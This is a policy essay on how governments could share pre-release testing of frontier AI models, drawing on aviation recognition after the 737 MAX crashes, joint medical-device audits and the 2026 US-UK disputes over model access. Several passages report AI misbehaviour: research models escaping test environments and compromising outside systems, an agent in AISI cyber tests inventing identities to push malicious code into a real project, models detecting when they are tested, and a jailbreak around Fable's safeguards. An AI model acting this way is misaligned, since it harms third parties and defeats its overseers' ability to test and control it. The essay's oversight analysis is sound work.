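On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a badly calibrated replacement sensor. The day before, another crew had experienced the same fault, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, telling pilots how to respond if the stabiliser kept pushing the nose down. EASA adopted it the same day. Both authorities let the aircraft continue flying while Boeing worked on the software.

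On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Soon after lift-off, the left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. The November instructions were not enough for the crew to recover, because after turning off the electric controls they could not correct the stabiliser by hand.

China grounded its fleet on 11 March, EASA suspended flights in Europe on 12 March, and Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, was therefore among the last to ground it. The FAA (2020) explains that it acted once satellite data and wreckage from the site suggested a common cause. A day earlier, EASA had cited evidence of similarities between the accidents. Whichever threshold was better, EASA could act before the FAA because it had kept the power to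 withdraw its approval.

### The joint review and the return to service

The FAA then invited other authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The review team had an independent chair and 28 members, drawn from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They worked from about May to September 2019 and spent two weeks reviewing compliance documents held by Boeing. Members could make recommendations without reaching a consensus.

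JATR concluded that the FAA had followed the process for certifying a changed aircraft, but that the process did not adequately address how multiple changes interacted. The team recommended assessing how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also warned that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety when a complex system behaves in ways the rules did not anticipate.

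For the return to service, the FAA made all the decisions about the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, for a total of over 60,000 hours. EASA carried out its own assessment with around 20 experts over about 20 months (EASA, 2020). These figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that EASA's review took closer to half of the FAA's effort than to a fifth.

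EASA extended its work beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight control system. Its report describes another danger, that a single failure in a bundle of wires to the stabiliser could have caused an uncontrolled movement. The original certification should have caught this under the existing rules. EASA's pilots also found that some simulated failures did not behave as Boeing's documents predicted, although they did not judge those cases unsafe.

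The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed in late January 2021. Both required the same changes to the aircraft, including software that compares the two sensors, limits the strength of MCAS and stops it from activating repeatedly. They also required broadly the same pilot training.

EASA's conditions for flying the Boeing 737 MAX differed from the FAA's in two main ways. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a falsely activated stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, because the vibration could distract them. At first, it also barred pilots from using the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect these approaches, and EASA was not fully satisfied by its own simulator tests. According to the FAA, all the authorities had reviewed identical data from Boeing.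 They could reach slightly different decisions without requiring different versions of the aircraft.

### What each side learned

Critics of recognition can point out that other authorities repeated the FAA's mistake when they accepted its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Both crashes killed passengers on airlines from countries that relied heavily on that approval. EASA had far more expertise than those countries' regulators but still missed the problem with MCAS, because its review relied on others' judgment of what needed checking.

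Supporters can reply that repeating the whole certification would not necessarily have caught the problem either, because a second team using the same assumptions about pilots could have approved the same design. Jon Horne of the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, saw "similar vulnerabilities in Europe's certification process", as Claims Journal (2019) reported. Supporters can also point out that the authorities shared their evidence, corrected the aircraft and kept the agreement.

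Both sides have a point, but the case is most damaging to recognition in which the first authority chooses what the second one examines. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, drew a similar conclusion. In September 2019 he predicted that other authorities would want a second opinion, according to the trade publication AIN (2019). In January 2021 he told the European Parliament that the agreement had led to progressively less European involvement in American projects, and that EASA had stopped this trend. AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021) reported that EASA would now make its own assessments of safety-critical systems. The change also applied to aircraft from Canada and Brazil.

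Ky warned that more scrutiny would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly. Ky still wanted to keep the arrangement, and in a later Aviation Week interview described the agreements with other authorities as a very good framework. Ky thought the lessons concerned internal processes and matters that needed more attention, such as the rule for changed products.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind that feature. The Act also gives the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them.

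Under the current US-EU procedures, the authorities still aim to reduce the validating authority's involvement, and they measure progress partly by the hours it spends. New technology and novel uses of existing technology are grounds for a closer look, and the validating authority may review documents on issues connected with past accidents. The authorities therefore still want r to be small, but since the 737 MAX crashes they have had a clearer idea of where a small r is dangerous.

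### What recognition could look like for AI

An AI version could use the same three routes. If Heron's developer corrected an error in the model's instructions, other countries might accept the change without review. A revised safeguard might need a short check of the test records. A new model, or the first version able to act on a computer by itself, would get a technical validation.

Sorting changes by importance would be harder for AI models than for aircraft. A small amount of extra training can alter a model's behaviour in areas that nobody meant to change, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The 737 MAX also shows the risk of judging each change alone. After several supposedly minor updates, Heron could be a very different model from the one the first institute tested. Countries could require a new full test after a set number of updates or a set period.

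The reviewers should also choose some of what they check. Suppose the first institute set up a tool badly and this spoiled ten of Heron's 100 tasks. If a second institute reran 20 tasks chosen at random, it would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If it reran only 20 tasks that the first institute recommended, it might miss all ten. Both approaches repeat a fifth of the test, but random selection doesn't depend on the first institute knowing where its mistakes are.

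With six weeks until release, a review that started after the first test would probably finish too late. In aviation, a second authority can validate a design while the first is still certifying it, which lets the second raise its own requirements early. British and Japanese staff could do the same with an American evaluation of Heron, reading the records as they arrived and asking for extra tasks. The developer would have to let them see the records, and rerunning some of the tasks would require access to the model itself.

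Other parts of the aviation agreement are harder to copy. The United States and Europe both build large aircraft, so each depends on the other's approval. Most countries in the Network would accept many American evaluations and offer few of their own in return, which would give them less influence over how the United States tests. A powerful country could also threaten to withhold recognition in a trade dispute.

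The bigger obstacle is that most AI institutes have no certificate to issue and no power to withdraw one. EASA could disagree with the FAA and stop the MAX from flying in Europe, but AISI could not keep Heron off the British market if it disagreed with an American evaluation. A country without that power still gains useful information from a foreign test, at a fraction of the cost of running its own. It would also need a law allowing it to keep a model off its market to give its public the protection European passengers had in March 2019.

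Countries could start by recognising one another's test records for a few well-defined tasks, with random reruns and full access to the transcripts, and leave each government to decide what the results mean. That would save much of the duplicated work without requiring ten countries to agree on acceptable risk. They could reasonably extend recognition to certificates only after the reruns had matched the original results across several models and the institutes had shown that they would report disagreements.

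## The case for jointly supervised private testers, as with medical devices

Recognition works only while one government trusts another's judgement, and European regulators trusted the FAA's less after the 737 MAX crashes. Several governments could instead jointly license and supervise private firms to test the models, and each government would read the same report and make its own decision. Five health regulators share inspections of medical device makers in this way.

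Suppose the ten members of the Network license five testing firms. Heron's developer hires one of them, which spends 6,000 hours of computing on the common tests and another 300 on each government's extra questions. The total is 9,000 hours, which the developer would pay for, compared with 16,800 under mutual recognition.

Governments would still have to pay for supervision, but five firms are easier to monitor than a stream of new models. A country with three experts could not test Heron thoroughly, but it could send one to watch a licensed firm at work and would have a say in which firms kept their licences. Private firms can also pay closer to what AI companies offer, which matters when few people have the skills.

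### How five regulators share one audit

The Medical Device Single Audit Program began as a pilot in January 2014 and has run in full since 2017. Its members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, whose regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The EU, Britain and the World Health Organization are observers.

The regulators first decide who may audit. A firm that wants to become an auditing organisation applies to them, and their assessors examine its procedures, head office and staff qualifications. They also watch its staff carry out some audits. The firm may not advise manufacturers on the systems it audits. After recognising a firm, the regulators check it every year and can withdraw the recognition.

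A manufacturer then picks one of these firms and pays it. The auditors work through a common list of tasks covering management, design, production, purchasing, complaint handling, injury reporting and the company's registrations in each country. Most of the tasks come from ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in this industry. Where a country requires more, such as a shorter deadline for reporting a death, the list includes that rule alongside the common one. The auditors check only the rules of member countries where the manufacturer sells or plans to sell. They return each year, and every third year they repeat the full audit.

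They grade each fault with a formula that an earlier group of regulators, the Global Harmonization Task Force, published in 2012. A fault starts at 1 if it affects safety only indirectly, as poor record-keeping does, and at 3 if it affects safety directly, as faults in design or production do. The auditors add a point if the fault repeats one from either of the last two audits, another if the manufacturer has no written procedure, and another if defective devices have left the company's control, up to a maximum grade of 5. A maker of insulin pumps that has no written procedure for checking its alarms would get a 4 the first time, and a 5 if pumps with silent alarms had already reached hospitals.

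The manufacturer has 15 days to explain the cause of a fault and send a plan for correcting it. For grade 4 and 5 faults, it must also show within 30 days that it has made the correction. If the auditors find a grade 5 fault, more than two grade 4 faults, fraud or a threat to public health, they alert the regulators within five working days, without waiting for the full report.

Each regulator uses that report in its own way:

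| Country | What the regulator does with the audit |
|---|---|
| Australia | Uses it as evidence about the manufacturer's quality system when deciding whether to admit a device |
| Brazil | Can rely on it, instead of its own inspection, for the manufacturing certificate that higher-risk devices need |
| Canada | Requires the resulting certificate before it licenses any device above the lowest risk class |
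| Japan | Can skip a site visit or ask for fewer documents in its own review of the manufacturer |
| United States | Accepts it in place of routine FDA inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem |

Only Canada makes the programme compulsory, and has done so since January 2019. Elsewhere a manufacturer can still choose the national inspection. The programme has more than a dozen recognised auditing organisations and covers several thousand manufacturing sites. The Canadian rule probably accounts for much of this participation. The EU has never joined as a full member. European certifiers may take the programme's reports into account, but they must still carry out their own audits.

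The auditors check that the pump maker has a sound way of designing, building and correcting its pumps, but they do not approve devices. When the company applies to sell a particular pump, the FDA or Health Canada considers whether it delivers the right dose. The five regulators were able to share audits partly because they left approval decisions out of them.

### A manufacturer that deceived its certifier

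Private certifiers have a larger role in Europe. EU law requires most medical devices to have a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices and their makers. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997. From around 2001 PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Before an audit, employees hid the industrial silicone and the records of buying it. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

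The French regulator found the industrial silicone in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British review in 2012 found that the implants ruptured at least twice as often as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

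TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and French courts disagreed for years about whether it was liable. The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take further steps once it had evidence that something was wrong. A certifier that announces its visits and reads only what the manufacturer provides is unlikely to find such evidence.

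In 2000 an FDA inspector visited PIP's factory, and the agency wrote to the company about serious faults in how it made a different product, saline implants. Europe and the United States had no shared audit programme at the time that would have given those findings to TÜV Rheinland's auditors.

The EU responded in 2013 by having experts from other member states and the European Commission help assess each notified body, and by urging notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made both mandatory. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. They also had to reapply for designation under the stricter rules, and many did not return. The shortage of notified bodies was so bad that in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to move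 to the new certificates.

The single audit programme shares some of the weaknesses that PIP exploited. Manufacturers choose and pay their auditors, and auditors announce most visits in advance. The programme reserves unannounced visits mainly for companies where auditors have already found serious faults, which would not include a company that hides its faults well. Joint supervision makes it harder for a careless auditor to keep working, because five regulators are watching and any of them can raise concerns. It does much less to stop a manufacturer from deceiving a careful auditor.

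### Two agreements without joint supervision

Europe and the United States tried a looser arrangement first. Under the medical device chapter of their 1998 mutual recognition agreement, each side would name certifiers to inspect factories and review some lower-risk products against the other side's rules. The importing regulator would normally endorse the certifiers' reports. The two sides planned a three-year trial to build confidence through joint training and observed inspections, but they extended it and the chapter never came fully into operation.

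The FDA was initially asked to rely on firms that European governments had selected, under a certification system quite unlike its own. In the later programme, it assesses the auditing organisations itself, alongside the other four regulators, and can use a report without endorsing anyone's conclusion. This difference is a good reason for governments to supervise AI testers together, instead of each vouching for its own testers.

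In Switzerland, by contrast, mutual recognition had worked. Swiss and EU authorities had accepted each other's device certificates under an agreement for almost two decades, and Switzerland had rewritten its rules to match the EU's new regulation. But the EU would not update the agreement without progress on a broader treaty about Switzerland's place in the European market. On 26 May 2021 the Swiss government ended the talks on that treaty. The new regulation took effect the same day, and without an updated agreement, Swiss manufacturers needed a representative in the EU and new labels. Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, estimated the initial cost at 114 million francs.

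Swiss devices were as safe as they had been before. Jointly supervised testers would limit the damage from a quarrel like this, though they would not protect governments from it entirely. If Japan left an AI scheme over a trade dispute, the firm that had tested Heron would still have its findings, and the other nine governments could keep using them.

### Who chooses the AI auditor

AI companies are about to hire auditors with no such supervision in place. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to outside assessment. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under dates the White House published in December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no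 deadline for finishing.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A developer could even hire the firm that helped design the safeguards under review. The gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules.

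An earlier American experiment shows how easily such conflicts arise. In February 2025 the US institute made Scale its first independent evaluator. The government would help create the tests, Scale would run them, and developers could decide whether to share their results with the institute. Scale mainly supplied training data to AI developers, and that June one of them, Meta, bought 49% of the company.

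The most detailed proposal for preventing AI developers from choosing their own auditors is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

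How testing firms are assigned can affect how strict they are. If one of the five licensed firms is known to be lenient and developers choose their own tester, that firm could end up testing most of the new models, and the other four would feel pressure to become lenient too. If a clearinghouse assigns firms at random, the lenient firm tests about a fifth of the models and gains nothing from its reputation. Neither the single audit programme nor Europe's system of notified bodies has this safeguard.

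But because the fees are optional, a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also describe an American body, and they worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. If several governments supervised the auditors, no single administration could remove one whose findings it disliked. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have already been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk.

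Existing laws could compel developers to undergo these audits. From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. If Illinois and the EU's AI Office recognised the same auditors, one audit could serve both, much as one medical device audit serves Canada and Brazil. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) made a similar proposal for the EU, calling for a body to vet, approve and periodically review outside evaluators.

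Such laws need to define carefully what auditors examine. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

### What makes a private test worth believing

TÜV Rheinland had access to PIP's factory for more than ten years, which illustrates Brookings's point about AI that access is not evidence. A tester inside an AI company can still run the wrong tasks, see a version of the model that nobody will use, or sign a contract that keeps the worst findings private. Similarly, OpenAI's advice on outside evaluations is that a useful report states the claim being tested, such as that a model has an ability or that its safeguards hold, and gives evidence that the result is valid.

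The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to turn such conditions into a standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum terms for a single evaluation, covering the tester's access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods and interpret results, disclosures, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, helped write AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard.

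SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and for another without safeguards. If its access was too limited to support a conclusion, it says so in its public report. It may accept money for the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove trade secrets, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio says whether any cuts affect its conclusions. It also keeps some tasks private, because a model that does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones may have learned the answers.

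These are good terms, and governments could write them into a licence almost unchanged. At present, though, testers follow AEF-1 voluntarily, and only if developers agree. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard assumes that testers already have enough access. It compares eight evaluations involving African evaluators with AEF-1 and finds that none documented all the standard's minimum conditions for those evaluators, although it adds that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A licence that demanded every condition from the start could leave the work to a handful of firms in rich countries. The supervising governments would have to get access for new testers as well as examine them.

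### What an audit of an AI developer could cover

An audit modelled on medical device audits would examine Heron's developer more than Heron itself. The auditors could check whether the company ran the safety tests it says it ran, who can copy the model's weights, who has authority to stop a release, and what happens when an employee reports a problem. They could trace one past change to a model from first request to final approval, as device auditors do with a change to a pump.

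Many of the risks are in these procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss what happens when a company uses it internally, often long before release, and whether the company's monitoring covers all of that use. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but recent disclosures from developers support it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that outsiders had no way to discover or verify it. The device audit checks whether manufacturers report injuries, and an AI audit could check whether developers report escapes like these.

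GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that auditors first assess how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as intended. It calls for continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A yearly visit is enough for a pump factory but would miss a great deal at a company that may replace its best model several times a year. The auditors would work under tight security, perhaps on the company's own computers, but the paper warns that giving a developer too much control over the auditors' notes and records could undermine their independence.

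Some of this has begun. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but gave them less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

An audit of procedures still cannot show whether Heron could help an unskilled attacker break into a hospital. Such audits reveal less about AI models than about devices. Engineers design a pump to deliver insulin and know fairly well what else it might do, so a sound design process is decent evidence of a sound pump. AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do, so a company with excellent procedures could produce a model with a dangerous ability that it neither intended nor thought to look for. Someone has to test each important new model directly, with its safeguards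 on and off, and again after major changes.

Auditing developers and testing models also require different expertise. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few existing frameworks cover both how an AI system is built and the results it produces. Governments could issue a separate licence for each kind of work. Audits could run all year, so that in the six weeks before Heron's release the testers would only have to test the model.

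They would also need protection against the AI version of PIP's trick, in which a developer gives the testers one version of Heron and sells another. An auditor inside the company could take a digital fingerprint of the weights the testers used and later compare it, without warning, with the weights running on the company's servers. The auditor would also need to compare the model's instructions and safeguards, which can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Apollo mentions that some models can detect when they are being tested. A surprise visit does not solve this problem, because the model may behave well for the test even if its developer has hidden nothing.

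AI supervisors can recheck a private firm's work more easily than health regulators can. A health regulator who doubts a factory audit must send people back to the factory, which may have changed since. A government institute that doubts a private firm's result for Heron can rerun the same tasks on the same version of the model, as long as the licence obliges the developer to keep that version available. Institutes such as AISI would therefore remain essential. They would test fewer models from start to finish, but they would need enough skill and access to catch a licensed firm's mistakes.

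## The case for testing at home first and sharing only methods

A jointly owned site, a mutual recognition agreement or a group of licensed testing firms can work only if the developer's home government lets outsiders examine the models. Supporters of national priority want that government to finish its own tests first. CAISI would test Heron, American agencies would fix any weaknesses the tests exposed in their systems, and Britain and Japan would wait. Meanwhile, the institutes would keep exchanging test designs, software and advice. This arrangement would save almost no computing, because each country that wanted its own result would still need 6,000 hours to get it. But it would need no treaty and would put few secrets at risk.

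In 2026 the US government repeatedly influenced who could use new American models. It mostly made requests to companies, but in June it issued an order that took two models offline worldwide for 18 days. In September it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

### Why a government would want to go first

A government that tests a strong hacking model on its own networks may learn how to break into them. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a controlled exercise in which he said Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (The Next Web, 2026). He cited the head of the National Security Agency. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that an unnamed US official later told the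 Associated Press that Mythos had only found vulnerabilities in that time.

Even the milder version gives Washington a reason to test first. British testers with the same model might find the same kinds of flaws, and so might anyone who stole the model from them. A few weeks' head start would let American agencies fix the worst flaws.

The developer's home government can also do more about a bad result. If CAISI finds that Heron can break into hospitals, US officials can press the developer to delay the release and may be able to order it to, while AISI can only warn people. American officials get more help from developers too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),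 Anthropic promised the government a significant amount of computing power, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

Giving more institutes access also raises the risk of a leak. If each of ten institutes has an independent 1% chance of losing control of Heron before release, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached an early version of Mythos through one of its vendors, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. According to Bloomberg's reporting, as recounted in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, one member of the group had some access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and the group guessed where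 Mythos was online.

Testers can also lose control of what a model does. During cyber tests at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the summer of 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and investigators found no real-world harm. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made since and the work that remained.

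These incidents are a better argument for tighter security everywhere than for excluding allied governments. The April group included a private contractor, and models have also escaped from tests that American developers ran or commissioned. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

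### What CAISI wants from the Network

CAISI's official account of its work in the Network is compatible with giving national work priority. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI's aims in the Network include promoting innovation and countering authoritarian influence. NIST also notes that the members' points of agreement from February 2026 reflect much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks.

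CAISI therefore has a lot to gain from sharing methods. If nine other governments adopt practices close to its own, American developers face fewer conflicting demands, and CAISI can make better use of its partners' published results. Sharing methods does not require the United States to show its partners an unreleased model, and NIST did not promise to do so in its announcement.

### Eighteen days in June

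On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It announced a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a broad release, and ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total before the launch trying to get around Fable's safeguards. The two governments' testers worked on the same model in the same weeks.

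On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and reported that it led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce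 the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States had no trusted procedure for settling such a disagreement. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and Rasser notes that some would call the June order retaliation. Whether or not they are right, an ally that relies on American models can lose access to them because of an American dispute that doesn't involve it.

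Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, CyberScoop reported, though the executive order had ruled out a licensing regime four weeks earlier.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

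The June order is the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for Commerce's order novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to every foreign national. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that using a model is an export. When someone in London sends Fable a question, they get an answer, but the model's weights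 stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

The department could argue that access counts as a transfer because a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay's counterexample is ordinary software. When a company gives a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States, the rules do not treat this as an export, even though a determined engineer could work out the source code from it.

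Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but doubts that remote use is an export. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

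In shared testing, the US government would have fairly solid grounds for requiring an export licence if AISI wanted a copy of Heron's weights, but much weaker grounds if AISI only wanted to send Heron questions.

### From an order to a series of requests

From late June the US government relied on requests. That month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes this to an anonymous source and describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman reportedly told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI executives said in a briefing that the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not exist yet.

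In July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the government was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own early-access programmes. Now they needed government approval for their lists of partners, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases, and the White House called participation voluntary.

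Both accounts could be accurate. A company can choose to submit its list while knowing that the government shut down a competitor's models a month earlier. But the reports cite no law that would have required OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over their lists.

In August, US officials met AI companies to finalise a security review for new models. The review covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published the framework in September. Allies therefore had no public text showing how long a review would take or when their own testers could start.

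### The September request and its reversal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Ticong reports that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic also restricted to US organisations, so the restriction does not fully explain the decision.

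On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

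An unnamed senior official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both companies declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, but no named American official confirmed the request in any of these reports.

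The claim about a long-standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, in the same weeks as the US government. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra first, but the overlap on Fable suggests that the US at least applied its priority more strictly in September than in June.

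On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher's summary of the article lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one newspaper, as the evidence for the request did at first.

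The Politico and Telegraph articles appeared seventeen days apart, but AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer than that. The reports mention no order or licence requirement behind the September request. That made the request easy for the White House to withdraw, and would make it just as easy to repeat.

### What the allies reply

Britain's main objection is that the models threaten British systems as well. The Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone. Hospitals and government offices in both countries use much of the same commercial software. If Heron finds a flaw in an American agency's email server, a British hospital may well have it too, and its staff would learn of it only when the Americans or the software's maker told them. If a US review finished the day before release, the hospital would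 still be exposed even though the agency was protected.

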